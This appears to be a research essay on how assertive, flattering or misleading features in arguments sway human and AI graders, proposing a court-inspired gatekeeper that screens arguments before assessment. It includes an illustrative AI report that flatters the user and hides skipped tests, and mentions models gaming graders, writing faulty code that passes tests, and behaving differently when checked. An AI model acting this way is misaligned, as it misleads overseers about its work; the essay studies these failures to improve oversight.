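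Confidence may sway graders more than length does. *JudgeProfile* (2026) compared text features with graders' preferences and found that assertiveness was the best predictor. The more assertive answer won about 65% of the time, while the wordier one won 59% of the time. But depth predicted preferences almost as well, and an answer may be assertive because its writer knows the subject, so these results don't show that confidence itself wins approval. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) reports that graders have a documented bias toward a confident, authoritative tone, even when the content is wrong. It also warns that a system may add fake citations if a grader's instructions reward citations.

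To isolate such effects, *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) inserts citation markers into an answer without changing its prose, or attaches a note that lends it prestige. Any change in the grade must then come from the appearance of authority. An evaluator could run the same check on a grader before using it, without knowing which answers are correct.

A model's confidence can also sway other models. In *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis*, three models examined photographs of crops and discussed their diagnoses. Grok-4.20 changed its diagnosis in only 1.3% of cases and was among the least accurate of the three. But another model, Qwen-VL, cited Grok's reasoning 324 times as its reason for changing a diagnosis. This count relies on Qwen-VL's own explanations, which may not be accurate.

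Simple instructions give graders some protection against persuasive explanations. When Cai and colleagues told graders to decide conservatively, they rejected 25% more wrong answers than when they saw the explanations without added instructions. When told to answer the question themselves before grading, they rejected 13% more. The conservative instruction raised one model's rejection of wrong answers by 22.7 percentage points but slightly lowered another's, so it also needs testing on each grader.

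### When a feature counts as evidence

A feature of an argument is evidence of truth-neutral persuasion if adding it makes assessors more willing to accept both true and false claims. Plausible explanations meet this standard best, because researchers have added them to right and wrong answers and measured the effect on both people and AI graders. But evaluators can hardly treat every explanation as suspect. Padding meets the standard for some graders. Emotional wording comes close, since it can change people's judgements without improving the reasoning.

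The case against conversational tone still needs a comparison using true advice. Flattery and assertiveness are correlated with success, but the studies that found this didn't vary them independently. They may work equally well for truth and falsehood, or they may just be common in arguments that succeed for other reasons. Models acknowledge the listener's view more often when defending falsehoods, but doing so was correlated with failure, so it is at most a weak sign that the claim is false.

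Misleading statements are different because they are a fault in the argument whether or not they persuade anyone. An evaluator who finds one has good reason to discount the point it supports, but finding one usually takes knowledge of the subject or access to the evidence the persuader left out. A text without any of these features isn't necessarily trustworthy, since a persuader can learn to avoid whatever evaluators look for.

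## What can AI evaluators borrow from courts?

AI evaluators can borrow the courts' main precaution of keeping misleading material away from whoever decides. A careful reader may spot a compliment or a slanted statistic and still be swayed by it, so someone other than the assessor should read the argument first and remove such material. Evaluators can also test this procedure on questions with known answers, which judges can rarely do, and count how many true claims it makes them lose.

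Rule 707 and Bellin's extension of the hearsay rule, both discussed earlier, are proposals for what courts should do with an AI system's output, not for how an evaluator should handle its arguments. The procedure in the table adapts court practice to evaluating those arguments. "Proposed" means that none of the experiments discussed so far tried the step. None of them tried all five steps together.

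| Step | Court practice behind it | Standing in AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| A gatekeeper who is not the assessor reads the argument first | The judge screens evidence for the jury | Proposed |
| The gatekeeper removes material before the assessor sees it | Exclusion under Rule 403 | Tested in a simple form, with an AI assessor |
| A plain substitute replaces an inflammatory or slanted version | Old Chief's offer to admit his conviction | Partly tested, with sources in place of explanations |
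| If the assessor has already seen the material, the gatekeeper explains why it is unreliable | The instruction to disregard | Partly tested, on people whom a model had misled |
| The gatekeeper logs each removal and the reason for it | The trial record | Proposed |

### Screening an argument

Suppose an AI system finishes a programming job and reports: "Your test suite is excellent, so I could be completely thorough. Every test I ran passes. Any experienced engineer would release this today." The gatekeeper, who may be a person or another model, considers how much each passage should change the assessor's belief and how much further it would sway the assessor. The system could make the compliment and the remark about engineers just as easily if the program were broken, so the gatekeeper cuts both. The sentence about tests is relevant, but the gatekeeper replaces it with the record of the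 test run, which lists 203 tests passed and 9 skipped. Unlike the substitute Old Chief wanted, which would have given the jury less information, this record gives the assessor more, because the system's sentence was true but left out the skipped tests.

Even a capable assessor needs a separate gatekeeper to screen out risky evidence. Wistrich and colleagues explain that American judges often apply evidence rules more loosely when they sit without a jury, on the theory that a professional can weigh such evidence properly. Their experiments give that theory little support. AI graders have also been swayed by plausible explanations, even on questions they could answer. Using two copies of one model as gatekeeper and assessor would add little expense, and the assessor would not see what the gatekeeper removed. But the copies would share any blind spots, so using a different model or a person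 for one of the roles is probably safer.

Removing material before the assessor sees it has the most direct support. Khan and colleagues' AI assessor was most accurate when it saw verified quotations without the persuaders' commentary. But the researchers removed all the commentary by a fixed rule. A gatekeeper who must pick out the misleading passages has a harder job, and may cut the sentence that explains why a quotation matters.

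Rewriting a loaded argument in calm prose probably won't make it much less misleading, since Cai and colleagues found that plain justifications misled graders about as much as persuasive ones. In another experiment, people did better when they saw a model's sources without its explanation. Both results are reasons to give assessors something they can check, such as the test record, instead of the persuader's description.

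When the gatekeeper can't tell whether a passage is more useful or more dangerous, Rule 403 would admit it by default. That seems right for a step in a derivation, which the assessor can work through. For a claim that nobody in the evaluation can check, the Canadian default is more cautious because the persuader would have to show that the passage is worth including.

Assessors may also wonder what the gatekeeper cut and trust the persuader less because something is missing. An evaluator could tell every assessor beforehand that the gatekeeper edits all arguments, whether the claims are true or false.

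### When the assessor has already seen it

Courts could discard a jury that has heard inadmissible evidence and start again, but Sandberg and colleagues note that courts are extremely reluctant to do this because a new trial is costly. An evaluator can replace an AI assessor with a fresh copy for little more than the cost of running it. This is better than any instruction to disregard what the assessor saw, because the fresh copy never saw it. Human assessors cost more to replace, and some, such as the only specialist on a subject, can't be replaced.

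In those cases the gatekeeper should explain what is wrong with the passage. Mock jurors disregarded a recording when the judge said it was inaudible, and in the conspiracy experiments a detailed correction reduced belief to below its starting level. A general warning icon in the health assistant experiment had no such effect. The explanation should therefore be specific, such as "the crash figures leave out the weekend" rather than "this argument may be misleading".

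A defence lawyer may question a prosecutor's motives, but Sandberg and colleagues point out that a judge can't, because judges must appear impartial. An AI gatekeeper has no such duty, but it still has a good reason to avoid questioning a persuader's motives. A warning that GPT-4.1 was biased made people less receptive to its accurate corrections, so attacking the persuader could lead the evaluator to reject true claims as well as false ones.

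The log should keep the original passage, the reason for removing it and the assessor's decision. An auditor could later restore the passage, show the full argument to a fresh assessor and see whether the decision changes. Courts keep a record for appeals, but appeals correct few mistakes about evidence. Wistrich and colleagues cite a count showing that appeal courts reversed only thirty verdicts over such mistakes in 1990, sixteen for wrongly admitting evidence and fourteen for wrongly excluding it. Federal trial courts held about 20,000 trials a year at the time. Perhaps trial judges made few serious errors, but appeal courts also defer to them. An evaluator who waits for complaints may also learn of few wrongful removals, so the auditor should check a random sample of removals.

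### What a screen costs

Any screen strict enough to stop false claims will probably stop some true ones too. In an invented example, a persuader argues for 500 true claims and 500 false ones. Screening reduces the share of true claims that assessors accept from 80% to 70%, and the share of false claims they accept from 70% to 40%.

| | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Likelihood ratio | Convinced assessor is right |
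|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before screening | 400 | 350 | 1.14 | 53% |
| After screening | 350 | 200 | 1.75 | 64% |

The screen stops 150 false claims and loses 50 true ones. An evaluator should compare it with the simpler option of telling assessors to be stricter. Unscreened assessors strict enough to lose the same 50 true claims would stop only about 60 false ones, under the bell-curve assumption behind d-prime. A screen that does no better than that has made assessors harder to persuade but no better at telling true claims from false.

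Whether stopping three false claims justifies losing one true one depends on how much harm each mistake does. If the claim is that a program is safe to run in a hospital, wrongly accepting it could hurt patients, while wrongly rejecting it may only mean another round of testing. For a claim that a research idea is worth trying, wrongly rejecting it may be the worse mistake. A bad idea wastes a few weeks, but a good one that nobody pursues could be a much bigger loss than three wasted attempts, in which case this screen does more harm than good.

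The screen also rejects more true claims when a larger share of the claims are true. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 claims are true and the acceptance rates stay the same. The screen now loses 90 true claims to stop 30 false ones. Accepted claims are still true more often with the screen, 94% of the time instead of 91%. But the number of correct decisions, counting rejected falsehoods, falls from 750 to 690. If both mistakes are equally bad, this screen is worth using only when fewer than three quarters of the claims are true. An evaluator who looked only at the likelihood ratio would miss this, because the ratio is 1.75 at both shares of true claims.

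By the earlier approximation, evaluators would need about 290 true claims with the screen and another 290 without it to reliably detect a drop in acceptance from 80% to 70%.

### Where courts are a poor guide

Courts seldom learn for certain whether a defendant was guilty, so judges have to guess how much a piece of evidence proves and how far a jury would exaggerate it. Evaluators with an answer key can measure both. Suppose a confident phrase appears in 55% of arguments for true claims and 50% of arguments for false ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.1. The evaluator adds it to some arguments at random and finds that it raises assessors' belief from 50% to 60%, as if its ratio were 1.5. On the measure used earlier for Lempert's model, excluding a phrase brings assessors closer to the correct odds if they treat it as worth more than the square of its true ratio. Here that square is 1.21, so the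 evaluator should exclude the phrase.

Evaluators also have no reason to copy exclusions that serve a legal policy rather than accuracy, such as the privilege for conversations with lawyers. They may remove material for their own policy reasons, such as protecting private data, but this can make assessors less accurate. Evaluators should mark these removals in the log so that nobody mistakes any resulting loss of accuracy for a failure of the screen.

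A more serious difference is that developers can train a model against a gatekeeper. Lawyers adapt to evidence rules too, but a model may make thousands of attempts and get a reward whenever one succeeds. If the gatekeeper always cuts flattery, training will favour whatever else persuades assessors, which might be better evidence or more carefully chosen misleading facts. This can go wrong, as it did when the programming model learned to write faulty code that passed people's tests. One precaution is to keep the evaluation gatekeeper out of training and measure the likelihood ratio again after every round. Even then, a model could learn habits that happen to defeat both the training and evaluation gatekeepers.

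Persuaders can fool the gatekeeper as well. Judges in two experiments admitted sound and flawed science about equally often, and a gatekeeper that made the same mistake would remove material without improving anyone's judgement. Gatekeepers could also cut more from arguments whose conclusions they doubt, which would sway the assessor toward their own opinion without the assessor knowing. To check for this, an evaluator could give the gatekeeper matched arguments for opposite answers and see whether it cuts similar passages from both.

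### Questions nobody can mark

Suppose the ratio of 1.75 came from logic puzzles and computer programs, and an evaluator wants to rely on it when a model argues about how future AI systems will behave. Nobody can yet mark those claims true or false. The evaluator would be assuming that the model argues the same way on both kinds of question, and doesn't take more care when there are signs that someone will check. The evaluator would also be assuming that true claims about future AI systems have support that false ones lack, and that assessors can recognise it. That is doubtful, because Jones and colleagues found almost no truth advantage among listeners who were unsure of the answer. The ratio is therefore more likely to shrink than to grow when applied to these claims.

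The share of claims in the new field that are true would also be unknown. If it were only one in five, an assessor convinced after screening would be right about 30% of the time, even if the ratio carried over exactly.

An experiment on research proposals shows how hard it is to judge work without an answer key. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) used experienced researchers' preferences as the closest thing to a right answer. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four people reading each one, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, their preferences matched those of colleagues outside their pair only 53% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

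Discussion alone didn't resolve the researchers' disagreements. Baig and colleagues report 49% agreement across all judgements after discussion. Agreement reached 68% only for judgements that researchers made with strong confidence after discussion, up from 59% for strongly confident judgements beforehand. The final test kept 92 pairs of proposals that one of these strongly confident researchers had scored at least two points apart. Other researchers agreed with those choices an estimated 77% of the time. That figure covers only unusually clear cases, and it measures agreement, not accuracy, so a proposal that misled every researcher would count as a good one.

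The discussion transcripts suggest how much a screen could help. About a third of the disagreements arose because someone had misread the proposal, both readers found the text confusing, or one of them didn't know of relevant earlier work. A gatekeeper could fix many of these by clarifying the text or adding the missing reference. But removing rhetoric won't settle another 44%, which came from different expectations about what would work or different views of what makes research valuable.

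Anthropic's Fable 5, the best model tested, agreed with the researchers' choices 60% of the time. With 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%, and every other model fell within that range. Baig and colleagues write in their online summary of *TASTE* that they think future models could close the gap with the researchers.

The comparison with people is somewhat unfair because only the researchers could talk to each other. In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, a member of the team accepted that it would be fairer to say models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals. Fable 5 did better when it reasoned for longer, scoring 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest.

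One of the models' mistakes closely resembles the trouble jurors have with instructions. Assessors were asked not to dwell on how well each proposal answered its question, but the models did so anyway. On 74 pairs of proposals that answered different questions, Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 69% of the time, which implies that it matched them on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that answered the same question. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models improved by 17 percentage points on those 18 pairs. The sample is very small, but within it, hiding the question reduced an error that the instruction had failed to prevent.

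Models do much better when they can get an answer by experiment. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently models choose and interpret experiments on eight AI research problems, while another AI agent ran the experiments and reported the results. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computation as the best human attempt to reach the same score, though the 95% interval for its advantage is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37 times. The two tests also used different tasks and mostly different models, so the lack of an answer key may not explain the whole difference.

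Skill at one task may not carry over to another, even within one field. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly failed to choose better questions. For an evaluator, a model's reliability on study design would have been a poor guide to how well it chose questions.

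### Borrowed and delayed answers

Evaluators without an answer key can use expert ratings instead, and can train a model to predict them. Evans (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, asked 6,749 scientists to rate ideas that models had derived from the scientists' own papers. Existing automated evaluators agreed only weakly with the scientists. A model trained on the ratings did considerably better, reaching the consistency of human peer reviewers. But the scientists favoured ideas that resembled their own, and a model trained to predict their ratings would probably learn that preference too.

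Ratings of finished work may be better informed. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 1,099 machine-learning proposals from papers submitted to a conference and labelled them with the soundness scores reviewers had given the papers. The reviewers could see how the research had turned out, but a well-written paper can mislead reviewers too.

An evaluator can test whether a truth advantage carries over by measuring it on held-out topics, which nobody used to design the screen or train the persuader. The most informative topics would have answers that the evaluator knows but the assessor can't check. An evaluator might start with claims about programs, then stop assessors from running the code, then take away the test records, and then cut the reading time. If the truth advantage fell from 30 points to 15 and then to 3 as these checks were removed, it would be unwise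 to count on any advantage where no checks exist. If it barely fell, the case for relying on it elsewhere would be much stronger.

Such tests need several subjects because a screen can learn shortcuts from any one of them. When Baig and colleagues showed models examples of the researchers' preferences, the models often just noted which techniques a particular researcher liked. In the discussion of *TASTE*, a team member doubted that progress on one hard-to-check benchmark carries over well to others, because models would probably already be much stronger if it did.

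Evaluators could also record which claims assessors accept, then wait for events to settle them. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) simulated this wait by giving models the research literature as it stood in 2025 and comparing their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models fell well short of the human research communities. *TastyBench* tested how well models could predict the rate at which papers gathered citations. Leading models did badly, although the paper suggests that citations may be a flawed measure.

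Publications and citations are awkward as later evidence of whether a persuader was right, because persuasion affects them. An appealing but mistaken idea may attract researchers and citations for years, so a persuader skilled at promoting such ideas would seem to have tracked the truth. The result of an experiment specified in advance is better evidence, since rhetoric can't change what the experiment finds. Claims about future AI systems could sometimes be restated as dated predictions about a named test. Claims in moral philosophy usually can't, which leaves only a partial test, in which the persuader argues both sides before different assessors.
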